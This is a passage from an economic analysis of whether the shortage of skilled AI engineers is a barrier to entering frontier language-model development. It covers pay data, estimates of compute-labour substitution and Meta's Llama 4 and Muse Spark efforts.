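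York's figure of 200 leaders is roughly consistent with what two other recruiters say. One estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can keep up heavy spending on pretraining, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Spread across those companies, 200 leaders would be about 17 each. The other recruiter told 智能涌现 that each large company has 10 to 20 people who earn more than 10 million yuan a year. But recruiters talk to each other, so these estimates may not be independent.

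### Pay by level

There is more information about pay, although much of it also comes from recruiters, who usually earn a percentage of the salary and have no reason to understate it. The table shows reported annual pay, including shares and bonuses where the source counts them. Yuan are converted at 6.7 to the dollar, roughly the rate in October 2026, except in Epoch AI's figures.

| Who | Where | Annual pay | Source |
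|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | DeepSeek | $100,000–200,000 | Epoch AI |
| Junior researchers | OpenAI, Anthropic | about $350,000 | Epoch AI |
| Ordinary researchers | Chinese AI companies | $300,000–450,000 | 智能涌现 |
| Top engineers in any field | Large US technology companies | $542,000 on average | Reuters |
| Most sought-after new graduates | Large Chinese companies | $750,000 or more | 智能涌现 |
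| Core specialists with 3–5 years' experience | ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot | $1.5 million or more | ChinaTechNews |
| Top researchers | OpenAI | over $10 million | Reuters |
| Top researchers | Google DeepMind | offers of $20 million | Reuters |
| A few people per company | Chinese AI companies | $15 million or more | 智能涌现 |

In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic paid early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for lower prices in China. It did not show how it made this adjustment. Its dollar figures imply that American pay was 1.75 to 3.5 times as high before adjustment, so the adjusted ratio may be less than two.

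The comparison may also be out of date. An employee of a large Chinese company told 智能涌现 that ordinary researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan ($300,000) a year, up from 1 million the year before. This is close to what juniors earn at OpenAI, though the two groups may not be at the same grade. Doctoral interns working in core areas at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can get 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half of what they earned in a month two years ago.

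Company accounts are more reliable than recruiters' figures, but they only give averages. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year. The average cost per person had been £1.1 million the year before, according to *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (IT之家, 2026). About two-thirds of the 2025 total was shares, so the increase may reflect OpenAI's rising valuation as much as any shortage of engineers. The office also employs sales and policy staff, and a few very highly paid researchers could account for much of the total. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at over $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year.

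The largest sums come from Meta's 2025 hiring round. One package was reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars over several years (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*).

### Why supply responds slowly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that higher pay draws few new people into the work in the short term, because it takes years to become good enough to help build a leading model. Economists call such supply price-inelastic. If pay doubled in a year and the number of qualified people grew by 10%, the elasticity of supply would be 0.1 (10% divided by 100%), and most of the extra money would go to people who already had the skill.

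A single company can expand quickly by outbidding its rivals, but this does not increase the total number of engineers. Vipra and Korinek conclude that for some roles, a new entrant has to hire people who already work for the market leaders. They assume that these people won't move to a company that is behind unless it pays them much more, which raises the cost of entry.

Vipra and Korinek's evidence for the shortage is fairly thin. They cite a 2021 McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents found it very difficult to hire AI data scientists and 46% found it somewhat difficult. But the survey covered organisations that use AI, few of which need people who can run a large training cluster. They also point out that AI developers were hiring engineers with no AI experience and training them in-house. This suggests a shortage, but also that a good engineer from another field can learn the job.

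Reuters reports that Anthropic has hired theoretical physicists and that other AI companies have hired people from quantum computing. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites figures from People in AI that show the number of researchers at Anthropic growing by about 150%, with a median tenure of 0.8 years. If that growth took one year, at least 60% of the researchers were new, so the short tenure doesn't necessarily mean that people were leaving. Anthropic has evidently stayed at the frontier with mostly new researchers, although many of them may have learned the work at a competitor.

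Supply also depends on the kind of skill. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks told The Verge (2024) that a growing pool of people could build and manage infrastructure, but that finding a top researcher was like looking for the basketball player LeBron James. This fits the spread of public training software and automatic recovery, which have made it easier to run a cluster but help less with finding a better training recipe.

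Vipra and Korinek think far more engineers can build models somewhat behind the frontier than at it, so they expect intense competition behind the frontier and only a few companies at it. More people also become able to match any given model as methods become public. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which would have been hard to believe in 2023. But an entrant that wants to reach the current frontier still has to hire from the smaller group of engineers who can build frontier models.

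### Ten thousand chips

Engineers take years to learn this work partly because they can't practise all of it on a small cluster. Some faults appear only when training on ten thousand chips, so a company needs people who have already worked at that scale to use that many chips well. Chinese companies look for this background, which they call "ten-thousand-card experience". According to 智能涌现, only a few large companies and top laboratories have enough compute to provide it, and even there very few people get to direct a run.

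Employers make the shortage worse by insisting on experience. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese companies now hire almost only graduates of top universities who went straight to a leading AI lab and completed whole projects there. It also reports that fewer and fewer teams do their own pretraining, which leaves fewer places to learn it.

A team can learn to train on ten thousand chips without hiring anyone who has done it before. The first team to do it had no such person, and its engineers worked up from smaller clusters, as others can. The amount of experience that counts as rare also changes over time. In 2024, people who had trained on even a thousand chips were scarce in China, and when an engineer who had used more than 4,000 left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away.

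A newcomer with access to enough chips could also train its own experts, but a large run takes months, and the team may need several runs before it is competent. Renting ten thousand chips for a month at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $14 million, which a large company or a government could afford but a university group rarely could. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, and that much of the world's AI compute was outside the top labs.

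### What an engineer can be worth

The companies with the most chips can pay the most for the same engineer, because the same improvement saves them more money. Suppose an engineer finds a way to do the same work with 2% less compute. A company that spends $5 billion a year on compute would save $100 million a year, while one that spends $50 million would save $1 million. Vipra and Korinek made the general point in 2023 that engineers who reduce the need for expensive compute become more sought after.

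The engineer's pay would normally be well below $100 million. If a colleague would have found the same improvement six months later, hiring the engineer gained the company only $50 million. Pay also depends on who else is bidding. If the next-largest bidder spends $2 billion a year on compute, the 2% gain is worth $40 million to it, and the first company has to offer slightly more than that. Without a second large bidder, it could offer far less. This may partly explain why pay rose so much in 2025, when Meta started bidding aggressively.

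宁明亮Seerning argues that companies also pay to avoid the loss they would suffer if a rival got the person. This "bottleneck premium", as he calls it, goes to whoever has the skill that is currently holding companies back. It would disappear if something else became the constraint, even if the person was as good as ever. If he is right, a $20 million offer largely reflects Google's compute budget and its fear of OpenAI, and is weak evidence about whether a newcomer could manage with someone who costs $1 million.

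### Does scarcity count as a barrier?

Scarcity alone is not a barrier to entry by Stigler's test, which counts only costs that newcomers bear and established companies do not. An engineer who can earn $10 million anywhere costs OpenAI as much as she costs a newcomer. OpenAI may have paid her less when it hired her years ago, but it now has to match outside offers or lose her. Reuters reports that OpenAI offered a few top researchers $2 million each, plus at least $20 million in additional shares, to stay after they showed interest in joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist. ChinaTechNews reports that one large company in China offered engineers at leading start-ups triple their salaries, and the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them.

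Some costs do fall more heavily on newcomers. Shares and bonuses often vest, so employees get them only if they stay for a certain time. Some of the OpenAI researchers had to stay for a year to receive their whole bonus. If one of them left after eleven months and lost the $2 million, a newcomer hiring them would probably have to make up the loss, even though OpenAI had got eleven months of work out of the promise. That cost would count as a barrier under Stigler's test, but a rich newcomer could afford it.

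Google DeepMind reportedly uses noncompete clauses to keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while it keeps paying them (Fortune, 2025). Established companies that hire from DeepMind face the same wait, but their other staff can carry on in the meantime. For a newcomer, the wait could delay the whole project, so it is closest to the kind of barrier that McAfee and Mialon define by delay.

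Access to compute can also let an incumbent hire people for less. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that OpenAI had not made him the best financial offer in 2023. He chose it because it was willing to put people and compute behind the work he wanted to do. A newcomer without many chips would have to pay extra to compete, and even that might not be enough. A newcomer with plenty of chips might have the advantage, since it can offer someone who is one of hundreds at OpenAI the chance to run a team.

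Very few core staff have left DeepSeek, and recruiters say it takes at least 20 million yuan to interest its senior researchers in a move, according to ChinaTechNews's summary of a report by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. Part of that sum is presumably the normal price of senior people, which makes loyalty hard to measure.

The most durable advantage may be knowledge spread across a whole team, whose members remember different failed experiments and know whom to ask about which piece of code. A newcomer that hired ten people from Google's pretraining team would get about 5% to 7% of its members. A competitor could in principle hire a whole team, and ByteDance seems to guard against this. One of its employees told 智能涌现 that the company keeps two teams of similar ability in core areas, so that the second can take over if a competitor hires away the first.

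Established companies also had to pay for this shared knowledge, which counts against calling it a barrier in Stigler's sense. But they acquired much of it when mistakes cost less. OpenAI's engineers could learn from GPT-3, which was comparatively cheap, before they had a far larger cluster. A newcomer can start small too, but it will then reach the frontier later. If it starts at full scale, its mistakes will cost far more than OpenAI's did.

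Bain's definition depends on whether a newcomer could assemble another team and expect to earn back the cost, regardless of whether newcomers and incumbents pay the same wages. At Anthropic's average staff cost, 175 people would cost about $210 million a year. Large companies and many governments could pay that, but there might not be enough people to hire. If a thousand people in the world can do pretraining at the frontier and each team needs 175 of them, there are enough for five or six teams, and a newcomer could fill its team only by breaking up an existing one. If a team needs just 17 experienced leaders and can train everyone else, a thousand leaders would be enough for almost 60 teams. The available head counts are too rough to show which case is closer to the truth.

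Epoch AI notes that AI companies are not yet profitable, mainly because of the cost of research. There could still be a barrier to entry if engineers and chip makers were taking most of the gains. The barrier looks lower behind the frontier by either definition, since a newcomer there can hire from the much larger group of engineers that Vipra and Korinek describe and does not have to outbid OpenAI for its staff.

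## Can more compute make up for less skill?

A newcomer that cannot hire OpenAI's engineers may still be able to buy more chips than an experienced team would need. The extra compute makes up for what the newcomer wastes through mistakes, such as failed runs and idle chips. It also lets the newcomer run more experiments to learn what a more experienced team already knows. A shortage of engineers would only add to a rich entrant's expenses if twice the compute made up for half the skill, but it could keep the entrant out altogether if no amount of compute did.

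### What it took to copy GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much extra compute makes up for a given lack of skill by studying how other developers came to build models like GPT-3. The prices in his series of reports for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, are long out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

Cottier counted about 25 people on OpenAI's core team for GPT-3 and estimated that the final training run cost around $12 million, with a possible range of $5 million to $33 million. Meta built its copy, OPT-175B, with a core team of 11. The project took 78 days, and the final run cost about $1.7 million. Cottier attributed most of the difference in cost to newer chips. Meta could manage with fewer people partly because it had OpenAI's paper and public training software to work from.

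He then asked how much a team would have had to spend on compute to match GPT-3 by May 2022, depending on how good it was. His formula, slightly rearranged, is

budget = FLOP × list price × K × D / U

Here K is a team's total compute, including experiments and failed runs, divided by the compute of the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays for its chips, and U is utilisation. A skilled team has a lower K and a higher U.

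GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $800,000 at list price with the chips always running at peak speed. In one of Cottier's examples, a team pays about $1 million because it owns its chips (D = 0.3), reaches 50% utilisation and needs only twice the final run's compute in total. In another, a team pays almost $9 million because it rents chips on a one-year contract (D = 0.63), reaches 30% utilisation and needs five times the final run's compute in total. Skill accounts for a factor of about 4.2 in the difference, and cheaper access to chips, which has more to do with wealth than talent, accounts for the other factor of 2.1.

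Cottier concluded that $2 million of compute would have been enough to train the model only for a top lab such as Google Research, DeepMind or OpenAI, using its best people. He concluded that a less experienced team of four could have trained it with $10 million, five times as much, if they had a combined two years of full-time experience training models with billions of weights.

He was only 70% confident in this, and his ranges for the two budgets ($0.5–5 million and $3–30 million) overlap. He called the model flawed because it is so simple. In the formula, utilisation rises in proportion to experience, which isn't true, and the formula leaves out how long a project takes and how hard it is to set up an organisation to run it. One of his own cases also fits the model badly. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, reached 38% utilisation while training a model with 20 billion weights,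 with two people doing most of the work. The main engineer thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 and only lacked the chips. Cottier suspected that this was overconfident, because the team never got to try.

He ranked access to compute as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, and machine learning and engineering expertise as the next biggest. Compute made up an estimated 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries, but he pointed out that this is a poor measure of how hard it is to find the right people. His cases can't separate the effects of the two obstacles either, because the developers that succeeded had both millions of dollars for compute and, with one possible exception, teams of at least ten. DeepMind and Google had plenty of both, and Rethink Priorities suggests they were held back by not yet knowing how useful such a model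 would be.

The same history includes a case where knowledge reduced the compute needed. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind published new scaling laws, which implied that GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text OpenAI trained it on. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with a third of the compute. A team that had worked this out in 2020 would have had a large advantage, but the new scaling laws were public from March 2022.

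GPT-3 was also a fixed goal that OpenAI had already reached. An inexperienced team copying it knew that success was possible and roughly what to build, so extra compute only had to make up for inefficient execution. At the frontier, a team also has to find improvements that nobody has published.

### What 809 finished models show

Researchers can now compare hundreds of models instead of a handful. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in performance comes from compute and how much from methods that particular developers keep to themselves. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted the equation

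ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

In this equation, y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. δ is the same for all models from one period and captures progress that everyone shares. ν is the same for all models from one developer, and ε is the remaining variation specific to each model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where changes are harder to achieve.

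The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts that effect into a multiple of compute. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407, and 10^(1.407/0.789) is about 61, so Microsoft's models did as well as models from small developers would have done with about 61 times as much compute. This is the 61-fold gap between developers that the paper reports. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

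Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all the models. Differences between developers explain 14–18%, and as much as 34% when only major developers' models of similar size are compared. Progress shared across developers explains much less. The largest share in the full sample, 47%, comes from differences between individual models that these factors don't explain. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile turn compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

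Mertens and colleagues attribute most of the performance of the best models to compute. The share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of their last. They summarise compute's share of performance at the frontier as 80–90%.

Such percentages depend on the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if one starts from a tiny model trained with about 10^18 FLOP. If one starts from GPT-3's compute instead, the share would be about 76% for GPT-4.5 and less than a fifth for Llama 2 70B, which used only two or three times as much compute as GPT-3.

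The breakdown of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Compute grew about 5,000-fold and contributed 2.9, enough to account for the whole gain by itself. Shared progress contributed 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta contributed 0.3. The two models' own effects subtracted 1.3, because Llama 2 70B did better than the equation predicts for a Meta model of its size and GPT-4.5 did worse than it predicts for an OpenAI model.

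Methods matter much more for small models. Among the main developers, the compute of the smallest model that scored at least 15% fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to this drop.

### Where skill hides in these figures

The regression doesn't measure engineering skill, and some of the effect attributed to compute comes from the work of engineers. The result therefore doesn't show that engineers matter little at the frontier.

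The developer effect mixes several things, and Mertens and colleagues list "engineering excellence" as one possible ingredient, alongside good datasets, fine-tuning methods and the use of teacher models. A teacher model is a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses for training, which is called distillation. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, so its 61-fold advantage may partly reflect OpenAI's skill and compute. Similarly, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the last model in the 50-fold decline, by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left. Minitron's recorded compute corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, which suggests that the figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

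The estimates are also vaguest for the companies that matter most here. Taken at face value, OpenAI's developer effect means that a small developer would need about 10 times the compute to match OpenAI, which is similar to Cottier's factor of five. But the standard error is large, and a rough 95% range runs from a fifth to over 500 times. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are equally uncertain. DeepSeek, whose engineering achievements are well documented, has the smallest advantage of any major developer, at 2.3 times. Either this test didn't capture its skill or the developer effect is a poor measure of skill.

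The data leave out failed projects altogether, because the main source is a public leaderboard of models that developers released and someone tested. A team that spent $50 million without producing a model it wanted to release would not appear there. If lack of skill mostly leads to abandoned runs, comparing finished models will make skill look less important than it is.

Mertens and colleagues' measure of compute also leaves out waste. They estimate compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. This counts the calculations that went into the model, not the chip time the developer paid for. If two teams train the same model, one at 40% utilisation and the other at 20%, they have the same c in the equation, although the second team pays for twice as much chip time. The formula also excludes restarts and experiments.

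If the two teams instead have the same chips for the same three months, the more skilled team can train its model with twice as many FLOP. That model then scores higher, and the higher score appears in the regression as an effect of compute. The more skill helps a developer get training done on a given cluster, the more of skill's effect is attributed to scale.

Using a very large amount of compute also takes skill. Even OpenAI's staff struggled to keep the GPT-4.5 run going, and Anthropic has a team called Science of Scaling. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models", according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an investor's account of a 2026 talk. The regression measures how well models perform once a developer has managed to train them at a given scale, so it can't show whether a beginner could have trained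 them.

The data also end in March 2025. They exclude reasoning models because nobody had published how much compute those models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models as a check, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, but still the largest part. When they repeated the analysis on a mathematics test, compute again dominated at the frontier, but the 41-fold spread within developers grew to 186-fold. They relied on an outside website's guesses about the size and training data of the largest closed models, but leaving these models out did not change the overall pattern. More recent progress may look different. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer credited algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

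The study is strong evidence that a developer needs a lot of compute to reach the frontier, but it doesn't show whether an entrant with plenty of chips and few engineers could get there.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists treat this kind of trade-off with a production function, which is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a simple one for AI research:

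progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), an essay about Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model, proposes a relationship in which doubling both inputs doubles progress, meaning the speed at which algorithms improve. One of the inputs is research compute, which is the compute used for experiments.

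With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, halving labour while keeping compute the same reduces progress to 0.5^0.55, or 68% of what it was. To restore it, a company needs 2^(0.55/0.45) times the compute, or about 2.3 times. Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, or the reverse. Making up for the lost labour would take five times the compute in the first case and 1.35 times in the second. He limits the formula to changes of less than about 30-fold in either input.

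Labour in this formula means the speed at which the same staff work, not the number of staff. Greenblatt thinks that making everyone twice as fast is worth much more than hiring twice as many equally good people, so losing half the staff should do less damage than the formula suggests. The formula may describe less skilled staff well enough if they are merely slower, but it doesn't account for those who would never find certain bugs, however long they looked.

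OpenAI's spending provides a rough check on the exponents. The Information reported that the company spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If a company divides its spending to get the most progress, and a formula like Greenblatt's is right, the exponents equal the shares of spending. That would be about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute, so a company with half the labour would need 1.6 times the compute to make the same progress. But a company that cannot find enough good researchers spends less on them than it would like. Labour would then matter more than its share of spending suggests, as Greenblatt's exponents imply.

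His formula favours rich entrants because enough compute can make up for any shortage of labour. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same formula to dispute METR's estimate of AI's role in speeding up research, published in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Tadepalli also describes the two inputs as more dependent on each other than the formula implies, because researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and compute is useless without ideas to test.

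A harmonic mean captures this dependence better:

progress = 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute)

If labour and compute both start at 1, progress is also 1. Halving the labour cuts progress to 0.67. Doubling the compute then raises it to 0.8, ten times the compute raises it to 0.95, and a hundred times raises it to 0.995, but it never quite reaches 1. With a quarter of the labour, progress can never exceed 0.5. After a certain point, extra chips add little because there are too few people to find uses for them.

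Both formulas belong to one family, and its members differ in their elasticity of substitution. This number describes how easily one input replaces another. Suppose that researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using twice as much compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1, as in Greenblatt's formula. If they hardly change the mix, it is close to 0. The harmonic mean has an elasticity of 0.5. Economists call inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With equal weights for labour (L) and compute (C), the general formula is

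progress = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The table shows how much compute a company would need to keep up with a rival that has more labour. It uses equal weights except in the row for Greenblatt's exponents.

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute needed with half the labour | Compute needed with a quarter of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 (Greenblatt's exponents) | 2.3 times | 5.4 times |
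| 0.61 | 3.6 times | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 (harmonic mean) | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

The elasticity of substitution between compute and skilled labour matters little for a company that is only slightly short of skilled people, but it determines whether a company with a quarter of its rival's labour can make up the shortfall at all by buying more compute.

### Why the estimates disagree

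*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the only direct attempt to measure the elasticity in AI companies, and it produced two very different estimates. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, pay, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could keep speeding up progress without more chips, which depends on the same trade-off.

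Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during those years, and companies used far more of it per employee. For each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.58%. If that figure is read as an elasticity of substitution, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, rather than a certain amount of compute. As the models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not replace the experiments with more staff. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra compute is worth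 nothing without extra people, and vice versa.

Engineers' reports give some support to both views. Hugging Face's small tests suggest that total compute may be what matters for choosing a training recipe. But many small experiments cannot replace a large one for the stability problems that ByteDance encountered only on large clusters.

The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for research compute, from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at all four companies in every year. In the version with large experiments, the number of experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it the same for every company and year, even though it is one of the two inputs whose trade-off they were trying to measure. They admit that this estimate "could be badly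 wrong". Their staff numbers also include people who do no research, and they pieced together many of the salaries from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor.

Calculating the price of compute differently lowered the estimated elasticity of substitution from 2.58 to 0.89, although the paper describes the results of all its checks as similar. An elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, so compute and labour would be mild complements even in the version that had made them substitutes. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave an estimate of 1.49. Because the estimate varies this much, it is weak evidence about whether a particular entrant could get by with fewer researchers.

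Whitfill and Wu now seem to agree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, describes their findings as "inconclusive". The paper also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. On that estimate, research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on experiments over time, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and senior staff from junior.

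Other researchers have mostly borrowed or assumed a value. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of how AI affects the economy, and similar models use 0.5 to 0.67. These values draw on studies of how easily machines replace workers in the economy as a whole. Tadepalli also applies the figure to compute that runs AI researchers and explicitly leaves out compute for experiments. The figure is therefore a guess about a related question, and the table's 0.61 row is only an illustration.

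*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, reports that economists' estimates of the substitution parameter ρ in other fields range from −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to elasticities of substitution between about 0.45 and 0.87. Davidson argues that these estimates probably understate how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research.

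Even if Davidson is wrong about that, the range is too wide to be much use. With equal weights, ρ = −1.2 means that a company with less than 56% of its rival's labour cannot catch up with any amount of compute. With ρ = −0.15, a company with 1% of the labour could still catch up in theory.

Some researchers assume that compute matters more. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), use a formula like Greenblatt's with an exponent of about two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour. With those exponents, a developer with half the labour would need only about 1.4 times the compute to make the same progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves labour out and assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and convenient for the calculation,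 so it isn't evidence that researchers don't matter.

Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment to settle the question. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to its research teams and measure how much more the teams with larger budgets achieve. To learn about entrants, the company would also have to vary how experienced the teams are.

### Buying chips instead of hiring

Even if compute can replace skilled people, it may cost more than employing them. Based on OpenAI's reported spending in 2024, halving its staff would have saved $350 million in salaries. By Greenblatt's exponents, making up for the lost staff would have taken another $1.3 billion of research compute, almost four times the savings. With the exponents that match OpenAI's spending, it would have taken about $620 million. An entrant would choose this only if it couldn't find the people or already had idle chips.

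The formulas also hold only if a company can use the extra compute, and large clusters are harder to run because they break down more often than small ones. If Meta had trained Llama 3 on 2.3 times as many chips, it could have expected an interruption about every 80 minutes instead of every three hours. A team that buys more chips to make up for inexperience therefore makes its own job harder, unless it uses them for many small experiments instead of one large run.

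A less skilled team could also keep the cluster small and take longer. A project that takes an experienced team three months would then take about seven. The delay would not have mattered much to someone copying GPT-3 in 2022, but it would put a developer aiming for the frontier four months further behind.

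## Have rich entrants been held back by a lack of skill?

Several of the world's richest companies and at least one government have tried to train leading language models when money was not an obstacle. Comparisons of finished models leave out failed projects, but some of these entrants failed publicly. None of these cases isolates the effect of skill, because all the entrants hired at least some experienced people and most had other problems that could explain a poor result.

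### Llama 4

Meta started 2025 with plenty of money, chips and data. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said it would have computing power equal to about 600,000 H100s by the end of 2024, and it spent about $72 billion on capital investment in 2025. It also had experience. Its Llama 3 405B model had come close to the best closed models in July 2024, and the report on the model lists more than 500 contributors.

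Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Maverick debuted in second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version came 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different tests to get better results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Maverick 14 points on the index it was using in August 2026, compared with 57 for Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's flagship model by then.

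A shortage of chips can't explain this. By Meta's figures, training Maverick took 2.4 million H100-hours, less than a tenth of what Llama 3 405B took. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost under $5 million. Maverick also learned from the outputs of Behemoth, a model with about 2 trillion weights that was Meta's real attempt at a frontier model. Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, then postponed its release and did not release it. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model.

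In July 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, blamed several of Meta's technical decisions. To save compute, Meta had made much of the model read text in separate blocks, which made it harder for the model to follow an argument across blocks. Partway through the run, the team changed how the model assigned text to its expert subnetworks and switched to web data that Meta had collected itself. SemiAnalysis also said that nobody had enough authority to choose between competing research ideas before they went into the large run.

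If SemiAnalysis is right, Meta was able to run a large cluster but chose a poor training recipe. The last complaint is about management, though. Some members of a team may know that an idea is bad, but the team may still use it because no one can overrule its supporters.

Meta had also lost many of the people who knew how to build such models. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people credited on the original Llama paper had left, several of them for Mistral. Meta still had far more engineers than Mistral. It evidently didn't automatically keep the experience it had gained in 2023 and 2024, as one would expect if much of the skill belongs to particular people.

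### What Meta bought

Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the whole effort. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Neither Wang nor Scale had ever trained a frontier model. Meta separately hired people who had. In a memo of June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg named 11 new researchers, seven of them from OpenAI.

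The size of Meta's offers is disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people could expect packages of that size, and that these were not signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied that he and his colleagues had received $100 million for signing. The Wall Street Journal later reported an offer to another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch joined the company later that year.

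Even the disputed figures are small compared with what Meta spends on chips and buildings. If each of the 11 researchers in the memo had received $100 million in 2025, the total would have been $1.1 billion, or about 1.5% of Meta's capital investment that year. Meta could clearly afford the researchers, but it was less clear that they would join or stay. At least two new recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks.

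The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push. According to *Life After Llama*, the lab was nine months old, and Muse Spark was strong in health and image handling but weak in coding and agentic work, meaning tasks carried out over many steps. Meta presented the model as a test of a new design that the company would use for larger models.

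LabIndex, a website that tracks AI models, reports that Muse Spark matched Maverick's performance with a tenth of the compute. This is weak evidence about the new staff's skill, because Maverick was a poor model for its time and other developers had also become more efficient in the year between the two releases.

Meta's standing against its rivals is a better measure. Artificial Analysis combines test results into an Intelligence Index, which it revised several times in 2026. Muse Spark scored 52 in April, for example, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) gives the same model 43 in July. Scores in different rows of the table are therefore not comparable, but the gap within each row shows how far Meta was behind the best model tested at the time.

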